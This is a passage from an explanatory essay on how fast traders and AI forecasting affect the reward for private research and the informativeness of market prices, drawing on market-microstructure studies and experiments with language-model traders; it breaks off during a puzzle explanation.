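Grossman and Stiglitz argued in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that a price can't reveal everything people could learn by paying for research. If it did, anyone could read the results off the price for free, so nobody would pay. But if nobody did any research, the price would reveal nothing, and the first person to do some would make a profit. In the stable outcome, the price reveals part of what researchers know, and they earn just enough from the rest to cover their costs.

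In the model, each trader decides whether to pay *c* to learn something about the value of a share. The others see only the price. Random changes in the supply of shares also move the price, which stops them from working out exactly what the researchers know. Everyone dislikes risk to the same degree, *a*. If some people do the research and others don't, both groups must be equally well off, and this requires

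variance of the value given only the price ÷ variance of the value given the research = exp(2*ac*).

Variance measures uncertainty, and exp is the exponential function, so the right-hand side grows with the cost of research. In words, people who see only the price must remain more uncertain than people who did the research, by just enough to make the research worth its cost.

For example, suppose research removes half of the variance, and each trader would pay about $50 to avoid a coin toss for $1,000 (which makes *a* equal to 0.0001). As long as some traders still skip the research, the model gives these results:

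| Cost of research | Extra variance for someone who sees only the price | Share of the research that the price reveals |
|---|---|---|
| $40 | 0.8% | 99% |
| $500 | 11% | 89% |
| $2,000 | 49% | 51% |
| $3,000 | 82% | 18% |
| Above $3,466 | 100% | 0%, because nobody does any |

The amount of random trading doesn't affect these figures. When it falls, the researchers' orders show up more clearly in the price, but some researchers give up, and the two effects cancel out exactly. The market also gets thinner, and if random trading disappears, there is no stable outcome.

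This cancelling-out depends on the assumption that every researcher buys the same information, so no unique information is lost when one of them quits. The assumption doesn't hold for people like the packaging supplier, who each know something different.

Vives (2014), in *On the Possibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, describes a way out of the paradox. Prices can reveal what traders know and still reward them for learning it if the asset is worth sufficiently different amounts to different traders. That condition may hold for a commodity that firms use in different ways, but it holds less well for a prediction-market contract, which pays the same amount to everyone who holds it.

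### Following somebody else's order

Researchers also give away information through their own orders. Suppose an investor spends $60,000 surveying the food company's suppliers and finds that its shares are too cheap. She buys gradually to avoid pushing up the price, and expects to make $100,000 before paying for the survey. When she is a quarter of the way through and has secured $25,000, a fast trader notices the steady buying. He buys ahead of her and takes two thirds of the remaining $75,000. She makes $50,000 in total from research that cost $60,000, so she doesn't commission another survey.

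The fast trader then has no order to follow and earns nothing either. If he had taken only half of the remaining gain, the investor would have made $62,500 and carried on, but he has no reason to hold back if a competitor would take the rest. She could also protect herself by hiding her order for longer, and would break even if he noticed it only after she had completed 40% of it.

This practice is called order anticipation. It is legal, unlike front-running in the original sense, where a broker trades ahead of his own customer. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gave the example of "sophisticated pattern recognition software" that detects a large buyer from public information. Some orders are easy to detect. *Back-Running* (Yang and Zhu, 2016) mentions a simple program that splits an order for 50,000 shares into 500 orders of 100 shares and sends one every second.

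A back-runner is a fast trader who learns from orders that have already gone through. One study adds a back-runner to a version of Kyle's model with two rounds of trading. An informed investor trades in the first round, and the back-runner then gets a signal of how much she bought or sold. Both trade in the second round. If his signal is accurate, her best defence is to trade less aggressively on her information in the first round and to add random purchases or sales to her order, so that he can't tell how much of it reflects what she knows.

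Yang and Zhu (2020), in *Back-Running*, the published version, extend the model to several back-runners. Its formulas can be applied to the carton contract, with the packaging supplier as the only informed trader. Her knowledge typically shifts the contract's value by $3, and uninformed orders typically add up to 1,000 contracts in each round. If back-runners see her first order exactly, the results, rounded to the nearest $10, are:

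| | No back-runner | One back-runner | Ten back-runners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's average profit | $2,630 | $1,940 | $2,040 |
| Back-runners' total profit | none | $550 | $170 |
| Uninformed traders' losses | $2,630 | $2,500 | $2,210 |
| Share of her knowledge in the price after round one | 31% | 23% | 25% |
| Share after round two | 65% | 73% | 75% |

A single back-runner costs the supplier about a quarter of her profit. With him in the market, the price after the first round reflects less of what she knows, but the final price, after the second round, reflects more. Judged by the final price alone, back-running therefore seems to help, but these figures assume that she already has the information. If it had cost her $2,200 to gather, she would have gathered it without the back-runner but not with him, so with him the price would have reflected none of it. The 2016 version of the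 paper includes the decision whether to gather information and finds that when information about orders gets cheaper, the investor does less research.

In the last column, ten back-runners surprisingly harm the supplier less than one does, because they compete with each other and because she adds more random trades, which mislead all of them. Yang and Zhu also find that when there are many back-runners, giving them more accurate signals can raise the investor's profit and reduce their own. So better detection doesn't always reduce the reward for research, and the effect depends on how many traders are using it.

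### Racing to use public news

Fast traders can also profit from information that everybody has. Suppose a market maker is offering shares at £10.00 when news raises their value to £10.02. She and five other fast firms see the news at the same moment. She sends a message to cancel her offer, and the other five send orders to buy at the old price. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so if all six are equally fast, her cancellation arrives first one time in six. Otherwise she loses 2 pence a share. Traders call buying at an outdated price in this way sniping, or latency arbitrage.

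Snipers know nothing that the market maker doesn't, unlike the informed traders in the spread models, but she still has to charge a wider spread to cover her losses to them. Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim developed this theory in 2015. They blame the rule that exchanges process messages continuously and one by one, and propose frequent batch auctions instead.

Aquilina, Budish and O’Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, show that slower market makers, who lose every race, can stay in the market but make no profit. In the example with six firms, *L* is the loss from being too slow. A fast market maker loses *L* five times in six and gives up the one-sixth chance of winning *L* that she would have had as a sniper. She therefore needs to earn *L* from the spread to make posting prices as attractive as sniping. A slow market maker loses *L* every time,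 so the same spread just covers his losses.

To measure these races, Aquilina and colleagues obtained nine weeks of messages from the London Stock Exchange in autumn 2015. Ordinary market data show only the trader who succeeded. The messages also include failed attempts to buy or cancel, which reveal who lost the race. In the shares of the 100 largest companies, they found that:

- each share had about 537 races a day, or one a minute
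- the most common winning margin was 5 to 10 millionths of a second
- races accounted for 22% of trading volume
- the average race was worth only about £2.

Six firms won 82% of the races. They took about 80% of the shares traded in races but had posted only 42% of the offers that were taken. Everyone else took 20% and had posted 58%. So slower firms were still posting prices in 2015, and in much of the racing a few very fast firms traded against the slower firms' outdated offers.

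The total cost was about half a basis point (a basis point is a hundredth of a percent), or 50 pence on a £10,000 trade. This was a sizeable share of the average spread, which was only about 3 basis points. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that removing the races would reduce the cost of liquidity by 17%, and that the sums at stake come to about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. Spending on this race produces almost no knowledge, because when a firm gets its order in 10 millionths of a second sooner, the price reaches the same level it would have reached anyway.

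### Cheaper small trades and dearer large ones

People who trade on their own research usually need to buy or sell a lot, so they care less about the spread than about how far their own order moves the price. The evidence mostly supports the investor Warren Buffett, who said in 2014 that fast traders had made big orders more costly, although small investors had "never had it so good".

The best test comes from Canada, where in April 2012 the regulator began charging traders for every message they sent to an exchange. The charge fell mainly on high-frequency traders, who cut their message traffic by about 20%. *High-Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades* (Korajczyk and Murphy, 2018) compared about 1.2 million large trades before and after the change. Wider spreads added about 3 basis points to the cost of a trade, but the price impact of large orders fell by about 15%. Overall,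 trades below about $2 million became more expensive, and larger ones became cheaper.

Korajczyk and Murphy also used each investor's past profits to identify those who probably had good information. When fast traders became less active, price impact fell by 28% for this group, while other investors benefited much less. Fast traders had therefore presumably been costing informed investors the most.

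Part of the reason is ordinary market making. A firm that sells shares to a large buyer will soon want to buy some back, in competition with its own customer. But high-frequency traders reversed their positions faster when a large order was under way, by 32.4% every 15 minutes compared with 21.6% at other times. Korajczyk and Murphy attribute the difference to what the traders inferred from the order.

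*High-Frequency Trading around Large Institutional Orders* (van Kervel and Menkveld, 2017) used four large investors' records of 5,136 orders for Swedish shares, worth $2.2 million on average. The exchange published the names of the firms on each side of every trade, so the study could track ten high-frequency firms. These firms at first traded against the large orders, as market makers should, but if an order lasted more than about seven hours, they switched sides and traded in the same direction. They did this most with the orders that contained the most information. They didn't switch at times when market conditions were similar but none of the four investors was trading.

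Menkveld's (2015) summary of the research puts the average cost of an investor's order at 14 basis points. The cost was below 10 basis points when fast traders mostly took the other side of the order and 22 when they mostly traded in the same direction as the investor. A one-standard-deviation increase in same-direction trading was associated with an extra cost of $4,480 per order, but only $850 more in gross profit for the fast traders. Investors seem to have noticed, because their share of trading volume fell by about half after the fast traders switched to trading in the same direction.

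Van Kervel and Menkveld don't claim that fast traders caused the extra cost. An order based on very good information would move the price a lot anyway and would also be the most attractive to follow. They add that the problem may have been worse in the past, when human brokers saw their clients' orders directly and could tip off their friends.

Investors can buy faster technology too, but it may not help them if somebody else operates it. Sagade, Scharnowski and Westheide (2026) studied 11,724 large European orders from May 2013 in *Broker colocation and the execution costs of customer and proprietary orders*. Some brokers kept their computers inside the exchange's data centre, a service called colocation. When these brokers traded with their own money, their costs were about 6 basis points lower than those of brokers without colocation on similar orders. Their customers' orders got no such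 benefit. The most likely explanation is that brokers monitored those orders less closely or that customers chose poor settings.

### Evidence that investors do less research

Higher costs for informed investors should discourage research. Research is hard to observe, so most studies look for signs of it in prices. If people are investigating a company, its share price should start to move before the company announces its results.

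Weller (2018), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Reduce Information Acquisition?*, used a "jump ratio" to measure how much traders had worked out before an announcement. The ratio is the fraction of a month's price change that happens around the announcement. If a stock rises from $100 to $110 over the month and $6 of the rise comes around the announcement, the ratio is 60%. A high ratio means traders had worked out little in advance. Across 54,879 stock-quarters (one company's stock in one quarter), a one-standard-deviation increase in algorithmic trading was associated with 9% to 13% less information in prices before the announcement.

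Algorithmic traders might prefer companies that are hard to research. To deal with this, Weller used the fact that US share prices move in one-cent steps. A cent is a smaller fraction of a $100 share than of a $10 share, which attracts more algorithmic trading to high-priced shares. The method works only if high-priced and low-priced shares don't differ in other ways that affect research, which is hard to guarantee.

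A randomised experiment avoids most of this problem. In October 2016 the SEC began the two-year Tick Size Pilot, which covered about 2,600 smaller US companies. It raised the minimum price step, or tick, from one cent to five for 1,200 randomly chosen stocks and left the rest unchanged. A larger tick makes speed less valuable, because traders can't step in front of someone else's order by offering a cent more, and they need to update their quotes less often.

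Lee and Watts (2018), in *Tick Size Tolls*, found that algorithmic trading in the selected stocks fell by about 11%. Four measures suggest that investors did more research before earnings announcements:

1. Price changes before the announcement predicted the news better.
2. The jump ratio fell.
3. More people visited the companies' pages in EDGAR, the SEC's online library of company filings.
4. Share prices moved less in step with the market as a whole.

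After the announcements, prices absorbed the news as quickly as before. The visits to EDGAR are the most direct evidence because they show people looking for information. But EDGAR filings are public, so the visits measure analysis of public records rather than discovery of private facts. The fourth measure is the weakest because a share price can move on its own through noise as well as information.

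The experiment changed more than the speed of trading. Spreads in the selected stocks widened by about 24 basis points and trading volume fell by 18%, but people offered more shares at the best price. An investor who can buy more shares without moving the price has more reason to do research, whether or not fast traders are present. So the pilot shows that a larger tick encouraged research, and the decline of algorithmic trading is a likely but unproven reason.

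Both studies concern news that would have come out within weeks anyway. Gider, Schmickler and Westheide (2021), in *High-Frequency Trading and Price Informativeness*, instead examined how well share prices predict companies' cash flows one to five years later. High-frequency trading started at different times on 13 exchanges, from 2003 in the United States and Germany to 2009 in India. Five Asian exchanges had none, because of taxes, high fees or rules against buying and selling a share on the same day. Gider and colleagues compared each exchange before and after its start date with exchanges that did not yet have high-frequency trading.

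When fast traders arrived, prices became worse at predicting cash flows. Their predictive power fell by at least half a standard deviation for horizons of two years or more, and by 0.71 standard deviations for five years. Mutual funds also held portfolios closer to the market average and made fewer trades that departed from it, as one would expect if they were learning less about individual companies.

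This is the most worrying result, because long-term information matters more than next month's earnings in deciding which companies should get investment. It also has the weakest design, since it covers only 18 exchanges and the start dates were not random. The researchers had to infer those dates from falls in trade size or jumps in cancelled orders. They checked several other explanations, including the growth of index funds and the switch to electronic trading, but other changes in the 2000s could have followed a similar timetable.

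### Evidence that research survives

Many studies find that fast trading improves markets. In 2011, Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld linked algorithmic trading to better liquidity. In 2014, Jonathan Brogaard, Hendershott and Ryan Riordan found that high-frequency traders on average trade in the direction of lasting price changes, which helps price discovery. These results concern very short periods. They show how quickly prices reflect information that somebody already has, but they can't show whether people have stopped looking for more.

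*Trading on Long-Term Information*, a Bank of Canada paper, addresses that question more directly (Garriott and Riordan, 2020). It uses data on 307 Toronto Stock Exchange shares from 2005 to 2015, and classes an account as informed if it repeatedly built up large positions in the right direction before surprising earnings reports. The informed accounts' cumulative profits rose almost in a straight line to 3 billion Canadian dollars, and after the financial crisis their trading volume stayed at around 5 billion shares a quarter. Their profits and volume should have fallen if fast traders were driving them away.

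The paper also found no link between short-term trading and the amount of information in prices, even when it used Weller's jump ratio and his method of comparing high-priced and low-priced shares.

These investors seem to have been very good at hiding. They spread their trades over weeks, mostly posted prices for others to accept, and were most active when uninformed traders were busy. Short-term traders failed to detect them and even took the losing side, selling to them before good news and buying from them before bad news.

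The method's main weakness is that it selects accounts that were right. It misses people who gave up research or never started, and an investor who repeatedly buys before good news will appear to be doing well almost by definition. Steady total profits are still evidence against a general collapse, but a smaller number of very skilled investors could have replaced a larger number of ordinary ones.

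The prices in this study also contained little of what the informed investors knew. About 80% of the price adjustment happened in the week of the earnings report and the week after it. Garriott and Riordan suggest that other researchers may find less information in prices because informed investors hide their trades well, not because they do too little research. They also suggest that predatory traders might help, because a trader who detected an informed investor and followed her trades would push the price towards its true value sooner. On this view, investors still do research, but the public price doesn't reflect it until the news is out.

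### Faster absorption of fewer facts

Most of these findings can be true together. Suppose a month's news will move a share by $10. Without fast traders, researchers' trades move the price $6 before the company reports its earnings, and the other $4 takes an hour after the report. With fast traders, researchers' trades move the price only $5 in advance, and the other $5 takes a second. The market will then look better in a study of the hour after the report and worse in a study of the weeks before it.

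Someone who trades just after the report benefits from the quick adjustment, but a manager who has to decide on an investment two weeks before it would have been better off with the old price.

The Canadian results are harder to reconcile with the others, because Garriott and Riordan used the same measure as Weller and found no effect. The choice of shares may explain part of the difference. Theirs were mostly large and heavily traded, which makes it easier to hide informed trades, while the Tick Size Pilot covered smaller companies. But Gider and colleagues found the largest loss of information among large firms, so size can't be the whole explanation. Theory doesn't settle the question either, because in Yang and Zhu's model back-runners can improve or worsen price discovery, depending on how many there are and how much uninformed trading there is in each round.

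The evidence that fast traders raise the cost of large informed orders is fairly strong, because Canada's message fee produced a clear change and the Swedish orders show how it can happen. The evidence that this reduces research is weaker, though the Tick Size Pilot makes it likely for small US companies. None of these studies found that research stopped, and Weller's 9% to 13% is a noticeable but limited loss.

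### How far the comparison with AI goes

The comparison works best for order anticipation, which depends more on recognising patterns than on speed. The Swedish firms needed hours to detect a large order. Van Kervel and Menkveld suspect that the firms' real advantage was extracting signals from large amounts of data, which AI systems should also be good at. AI systems may also find large orders easier to detect on Polymarket, where the public ledger lets a back-runner see an order almost exactly, unless the trader spreads it over several wallets. In a thin market, the trader also has little uninformed trading to hide behind.

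Sniping will also occur in any prediction market with a continuous order book. A trader whose AI reads a court ruling in two seconds can buy from market makers who need a minute to read it. But once several traders have equally good AI, they compete on speed again, and the winner adds almost no information to the price.

The comparison with high-frequency traders fails when AI does the research itself. Those traders mostly hold shares for less than a day and don't study companies, so if they discourage an analyst, nobody replaces her work. An AI forecaster that drives her out of business may do the same analysis better. In the Grossman and Stiglitz example, when the cost of research falls from $2,000 to $40, the share of the research that the price reveals rises from 51% to 99%. Markets could therefore lose most of their human analysts and still have more informative prices, at least about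 anything AI can learn from public records.

AI does much less to reduce the cost of surveying suppliers or visiting a factory. If it makes the resulting trading orders easier to detect, the reward for this kind of research falls while the cost stays the same, as with the investor who spent $60,000 to earn $50,000. The packaging supplier has no research costs to recover, because she learns about the food company's orders through her work. Back-running would reduce her profit, but she would still have a reason to trade unless the profit was too small to be worth her time. The evidence from stock markets is therefore most relevant to people who must pay for private information.

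AI could also help these people hide their trades. An investor's own AI could vary the size and timing of her orders, as Yang and Zhu recommend, or wait for busy periods, as the Toronto investors did. She would need to control it herself or monitor it closely, because the customers of the well-equipped European brokers gained nothing from their brokers' technology.

Hiding may not work as well against AI as it did in Toronto. Garriott and Riordan point out that a follower needs patience and a lot of capital to profit from an investor who trades over several weeks, and short-term traders didn't seem to have them. An AI trader could follow a slow order for weeks. It could also hold its contracts until they settle, as most market makers on prediction markets already do.

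## When AI analysis of public records displaces private observations

Back-running takes profit from people who trade on private knowledge. AI could also lead them to trade less on it. Someone whose AI has predicted most of a company's sales from public records has less reason to act on a clue from a supplier. Shimao built a model in which investors with better AI forecast more accurately, but the market price reveals less of what they privately know. That price also becomes more useful to people who can't analyse public records well.

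### Why a better forecast leaves less for a clue to add

The investors in the model trade an asset whose payoff depends on something nobody sees directly, such as a company's current sales. They all have the same public record of past prices, payouts and economic statistics. A stronger AI extracts more from this same record than a weaker one. Each investor also has a private clue, which equals the true figure plus an error of her own. Random orders from people who trade for other reasons stop the price from revealing the average clue exactly.

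An investor buys more when her forecast is further above the price, and less when she is cautious or unsure. If her clue rises by one unit while the price stays the same, she buys an extra

β / (γ*v*)

shares. Here β (beta) is how far the clue moves her forecast, γ (gamma) is how much she dislikes risk, and *v* is the uncertainty that remains in her forecast of the payoff.

Better AI lowers both β and *v*. It lowers β because a clue matters less to someone who already has a good estimate. It lowers *v* because a good estimate leaves less risk, which encourages her to take larger positions. In one of Shimao's examples, the error in each clue has a variance of 1, γ is 1, and unforeseeable events add a variance of 1 to the payoff:

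| | Weaker AI | Stronger AI |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about sales before using the clue | 1 | 0.25 |
| Weight on the clue (β) | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Remaining uncertainty about the payoff (*v*) | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Extra shares bought per unit of clue | 0.33 | 0.17 |

The weight on the clue falls by 60% but the risk falls by only 20%, so the investor trades half as much on the same clue. The risk falls less because even perfect knowledge of current sales wouldn't remove the risk from unforeseeable events. Without that remaining risk, the weight and the risk would fall by the same percentage, and the investor would trade as much on the clue as before.

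To measure how much private information reaches the price, Shimao removes the part that comes from public analysis. The remainder is the investors' combined response to their clues, plus noise from the random orders. The precision of this signal is the square of the combined response divided by the variance of the random orders. If every investor in the example upgraded, the response would halve and the precision would fall to a quarter.

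This result assumes that the public record and the clue are about the same thing. In the carton contract, the shipping data and the packaging supplier's knowledge of orders are unrelated, which reverses the effect. The shipping pattern typically moves the contract's value by $10, a variance of 100. Suppose unforeseeable events add a variance of 25. If the supplier can't read the shipping data and doesn't learn from the price, her remaining variance is 125. With an AI that reads the data perfectly, it is 25. Her clue changes her forecast by the same amount in both cases, so with the AI she should buy five times as many contracts on it. AI therefore tends to displace clues that overlap with public records, but it can encourage trading on clues that don't. Many real clues overlap partly. In simulations where the payoff depended partly on things the clues didn't cover, Shimao still found that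 prices became less informative to advanced observers and more informative to limited ones.

### How investors who never upgrade add to the loss

Shimao's main calculation uses a larger market with two groups of investors. At first, everyone's AI reads only the latest economic statistics. Then the larger group, 55% of the market, switches to an AI that also reads three earlier periods of prices, payouts and statistics. At the first auction after the switch, the precision of new private information falls from 2.47 to 2.26. After all investors have retrained their forecasts on the new prices, it is 2.07, a total drop of 16%.

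The upgraded investors account for all of the first drop. Their lower weight on clues would have reduced precision by 15% on its own, but their greater confidence would have raised it by 11%.

The second drop comes from the investors who didn't upgrade. Once the stronger AI is trading, the price contains more analysis, so they learn to rely more on the price and less on their own clues. Precision fell to 1.99 when Shimao let only this group retrain, but rose slightly, to 2.27, when only the upgraded group retrained. So a person who doesn't use a better AI may still contribute less of what she knows once she notices that prices have become more reliable.

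### One price, two observers

The shopkeeper, who can't analyse shipping data, and the bank, which runs the traders' AI model itself, learn different things from the same carton price. Shimao gives an equation that relates the two:

*I*(θ; *p* | *F*) = *I*(θ; *p* | *U*) + [*I*(θ; *U* | *F*) − *I*(θ; *U* | *F*, *p*)].

*I* measures information as a reduction in uncertainty, and the vertical bar means "for someone who already knows". θ (theta) is the figure everyone wants to know, *p* is the price, *F* is what a simple analysis extracts from the public record, and *U* is what an advanced analysis extracts.

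The left side is what the shopkeeper learns from the price. The first term on the right is what the bank learns from it, which must be new information that even advanced public analysis could not supply. The bracket is the advantage of the bank's analysis before anyone sees the price, minus the advantage that remains afterwards. If seeing the price shrinks this advantage, the shopkeeper has learned some of the analysis from the price. Shimao calls the first term "discovery" and the bracket "sharing".

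In the main simulated market, the figures are as follows (in nats, a unit of information based on natural logarithms):

| | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery: what the advanced observer learns from the price | 0.178 | 0.154 |
| Sharing: public analysis passed on by the price | 0.179 | 0.329 |
| Total: what the limited observer learns from the price | 0.357 | 0.484 |

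Discovery falls by 13%, while the limited observer's total rises by 36%. The practical effect on the advanced observer is small. After seeing the price, her uncertainty (measured as variance) is about 5% higher than before the upgrade. The limited observer's uncertainty is 22% lower than before, though still higher than hers.

Sharing can also be negative. Suppose a pension fund has announced share purchases that will push up the price for reasons unrelated to sales. The announcement alone contains no information about sales, but an observer who works out its effect can subtract it from the price and learn more about sales from the price than someone who can't do that calculation.

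When sharing is positive, it also weakens the case for buying better AI. In the main market, a single investor's benefit from an upgrade falls from 0.0233 to 0.0102 monetary units in the model as others adopt it. As in Grossman and Stiglitz's model, people can learn part of what others paid to work out by looking at the price. Competition between traders therefore doesn't have to produce an endless race for more computing power.

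These calculations assume that each AI finds the best forecasting rule available to it. Shimao also simulated a market whose traders were small neural networks, which learn from limited data and can fall short of the best rule. As larger networks spread, seeing the price improved a limited observer's forecasts by 12.4% more than before and an advanced observer's by 6.8% less. The benefit of upgrading fell by 44%. All three effects had the same direction in every run, but there were only three runs, and the networks were still changing their trading rules after twelve rounds of retraining. In a separate experiment on the first auction after an upgrade, larger networks reduced the precision of private information in only four of six comparisons.

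### Tests with company earnings and language models

Shimao looked for the difference between the two observers in real data, using 58,807 quarterly forecasts for US companies from 2018 to 2025. A simple statistical model used 14 facts about each company to predict how far its next earnings would differ from analysts' expectations. A more flexible model used 54 facts, including a longer history of prices and accounts. Adding the latest share price, market value and monthly return reduced the simple model's squared error by 0.60% and the flexible model's by 0.14%.

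The same market information was therefore about four times as useful to the weaker forecaster, although it helped neither much. This supports the idea that a price is less useful to someone who has already done the analysis. It isn't evidence that AI trading has changed prices, because Shimao didn't compare markets with more and less AI trading.

The language-model test is closer to the supplier's situation. Shimao gave two models, GPT-5.2 and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, anonymous accounts and past share returns for 50 company-quarters. The prompt also included a fictional note from independent researchers that predicted an upcoming earnings surprise of either −0.8 or +0.8. Changing the note moved GPT-5.2's forecast by 1.20 on average and GPT-6.1 Sol's by 1.13, about 6% less. The newer model responded less in 42 of the 50 cases.

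The difference is consistent but small, and better analysis of public data may not be the cause:

- Without the past returns, the newer model responded only 3% less. But adding the returns made both models respond more to the note, and the theory predicts that useful public information should make them respond less.
- In a separate check, the returns didn't improve predictions of the actual earnings, so there may have been nothing useful in them to extract.
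- In an earlier trial with 20 other company records, most of the difference between the models remained when Shimao secretly replaced the company-specific part of the returns with another company's.

The newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, may just treat uncertain evidence differently from GPT-5.2. When Shimao doubled the error stated in the note, GPT-6.1 Sol's response fell by 0.31 and GPT-5.2's by 0.20, on a scale where 1 means following the note completely.

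Both models do follow the theory when the numbers are explicit. In an artificial problem, the best weight on a private estimate was 0.67 with no useful public observations, 0.52 with two and 0.24 with twelve. Both models reproduced these weights almost exactly. A capable AI can therefore discount a private estimate correctly when the problem specifies how informative the public record is, but this is much harder to determine for a real company.

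### Fading profits from reading the news

If prices reflect what AI works out from public records, running the same analysis should become less profitable. Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, found some evidence of this. They asked GPT-4 whether headlines about 4,123 US companies were good or bad news for the share price. The headlines date from October 2021 to May 2024, after the model's training data ends, so it couldn't have learned the later price moves in training.

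Most of the price reaction to overnight news came before anyone could trade at the market's opening. Prices then kept moving for another day or two in the direction GPT-4 had indicated, especially for small companies and bad news. Buying after good headlines and selling after bad ones earned an average of 0.34% a day before trading costs, but costs of 0.2% for each purchase and sale were enough to make the strategy unprofitable.

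The strategy also got worse over time. Its Sharpe ratio, a measure of average return relative to its variability, was 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021, 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. In Lopez-Lira and Tang's model, this happens because traders who use the same AI all act on its reading of the news at once. Their orders immediately move the price to the level it would otherwise have reached a day or two later, so people who never read the headline see a price that reflects it.

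Lopez-Lira and Tang call this evidence suggestive and accept that changing market conditions may have contributed. The timing also fits their explanation poorly, because the largest fall was between late 2021 and 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022. They point out that an earlier OpenAI model was available from March and that hedge funds' use of generative AI rose sharply that year, but few traders can have been using it to read headlines in early 2022. Because headlines are public, the result concerns sharing and doesn't show whether private clues still reach the price.

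Share prices don't yet seem to reflect everything that AI can find in public text. In *ChatGPT as a Time Capsule*, Lehner and Lopez-Lira (2026) used language models whose knowledge stopped at a fixed date. The information the models extracted from older public text was associated with companies' later results and share returns, beyond what standard valuation measures captured.

### Why more data can still make prices more informative

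Other theories of abundant data reach more optimistic conclusions, partly because their measures differ. *Equilibrium Data Mining and Data Abundance* (Dugast and Foucault, 2025) models fund managers who search data for a predictor of an asset's payoff and stop when they find one that is good enough. More data improves the best predictors but can also make managers search less hard. In the model, abundant data still always makes prices more informative, which can reduce managers' average performance by leaving them less to exploit.

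Price informativeness here means how well the price reflects the asset's payoff, whatever the source of the information. It can rise even when the price reflects less private information, as happened in the carton market when AI traders replaced the suppliers. So Dugast and Foucault's result doesn't contradict Shimao's. Their result also depends on how the model describes the search. An earlier version of *Equilibrium Data Mining and Data Abundance* found that more computing power made prices more informative but that more data could make them less informative.

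An older model, from Dugast and Foucault's *Data Abundance and Asset Price Informativeness* (2017), is closer to the problem of displaced observations. Filtering the noise out of data takes time, so rough signals are available before precise ones. When rough signals become cheap, more traders act on them early, and the price becomes more informative in the short run. That reduces the profit from producing a precise signal later, so in the long run the price may be no more informative, or even less so. An AI that summarises public filings within seconds could make it less profitable for an analyst to spend a month visiting factories, even if her conclusions would have been better.

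### Which results are proved

Shimao proves that precision falls when investors first deploy better AI, but only under three conditions: the clues and the payoff concern the same thing, each AI has the best forecasting rule available to it, and each AI gives a clue the same weight in all market conditions. Without the third condition, the result can fail. In Shimao's counterexample, a better AI learns to tell unusually large economic announcements from ordinary ones, and gives clues more weight after the large ones and less after the ordinary ones. Its forecasts improve, and the average precision of private information in the price rises by about 42%. Modern AI systems can vary the weight they give to evidence, so this exception may matter in practice.

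Another theorem shows that less discovery, more sharing and a smaller benefit from upgrading can occur together. It covers only the early stage of adoption in a very simple market. The 16%, 13% and 36% figures are exact calculations for one invented market, so they show that the effects can be noticeable but don't predict their size in real markets.

The direction of the effects is more robust. Shimao tried 180 variations of the market, with different levels of noise, caution and clue quality. All three effects appeared in each of the 147 variations where the calculation reached a usable equilibrium. This count excludes the other 33, and all 180 share the same basic design.

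### When clues cost money or AI collects them

Investors in the model receive their clues free and can't choose how many to collect. Shimao also holds the quality of the clues fixed, so the 16% loss comes entirely from people trading less on what they already know and doesn't include any loss from people who stop looking for clues.

That omission could be important. Shimao's formula for the benefit of more computing power can also be used to value a clue. In the main market, a clue is worth 0.060 monetary units to an investor in the upgrading group before the upgrade, and 0.031 after the upgrade and retraining. For an investor who doesn't upgrade, the value falls by 22%. If collecting a clue cost 0.045, it would be worth paying for in the upgrading group before the upgrade but not after, so some investors would stop collecting clues and the price would lose more than 16% of its precision.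 The loss would be limited because, as people stopped, the price would reveal less and clues would become more valuable to those still collecting them.

The packaging supplier would still have her clue about the food company's sales, because she pays nothing for it, but she would trade on it less if her AI had already predicted those sales from public records.

AI agents could also collect private observations themselves, for example by phoning hundreds of packaging firms or reading unpublished sales records that a company shares with them. Better clues would offset some of the displacement. In the example where the stronger AI halved trading on each clue, that trading would return to its original level if the AI also reduced the variance of the clue's error from 1 to 0.4. If the clue were even more accurate, investors would trade on it more than they did before AI arrived. If an agent asked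 the supplier what she knew, her knowledge could reach the price even if she never traded, provided she had a reason to answer truthfully.

This works only if the agents make different mistakes. In Shimao's model, each investor's clue has an independent error, and these errors cancel out when everyone trades. If a thousand agents phone the same ten firms, or run on the same model and misread the answers in the same way, their errors will remain in the price no matter how many of them trade.

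## Whether AI traders can pool private information

Suppose the packaging supplier and other people with clues stop trading and each give their clue to an AI agent. The price will combine what they know only if the agents trade on the clues and learn from one another's trades. The economist Spyros Galanis tested this in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*. His agents pooled their information well when each had little to work out about the others, but they usually failed when the reasoning took more steps.

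### Three agents and four kinds of market

Galanis ran 1,772 markets in January 2026. In each, three agents, A, B and C, traded a contract that paid 1 if a fictional company's profits passed a target and 0 otherwise. The payoff depended on three facts, such as whether sales in country A were strong, each equally likely to be true or false. The agents took turns trading with an automated market maker, which set the price by a formula, so they never had to wait for a counterparty. An agent that looked only one trade ahead would earn the most by moving the price to its own estimate.

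In the three easier kinds of market, each agent knew only about its own country, while in the hardest, each knew about the other two countries but not its own. The agents' combined information was always enough to answer the question, and they all knew the payment rule and which facts each agent could see.

| Market | The contract pays if sales are strong in | Sales are actually strong in | Price after each agent trades, if all reason perfectly | Median probability the agents gave to the correct outcome |
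|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | at least two countries | A, B and C | 75%, 100%, 100% | almost 100% |
| Medium | all three countries | A and B | 25%, 50%, 0% | almost 100% |
| Hard | all three countries | A, B and C | 25%, 50%, 100% | 73% |
| Very hard | exactly two countries | A, B and C | 50%, 50%, 0% | 50% |

In the hard market, agent A knows that sales in its own country are strong, so there is a 25% chance that they are strong in all three. Agent B sees that the price isn't zero, concludes that sales in country A are strong, and raises the price to 50%. Agent C can infer from the two prices that sales in both other countries are strong, so it should raise the price to 100%. The medium market is easier because agent C knows that sales in its own country are weak, so they can't be strong in all three, whatever the others know.

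### Learning from a price that doesn't move

The very hard market is a disguised version of the dirty-faces puzzle. In a small version of the puzzle, Mia and Leo can see each other's faces but not their own, and a teacher tells them that at least one face is dirty. If Leo's face were clean, Mia would know that hers was dirty. When she says she doesn't know, Leo can conclude that his own face is dirty.

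With three traders, the reasoning takes another step:

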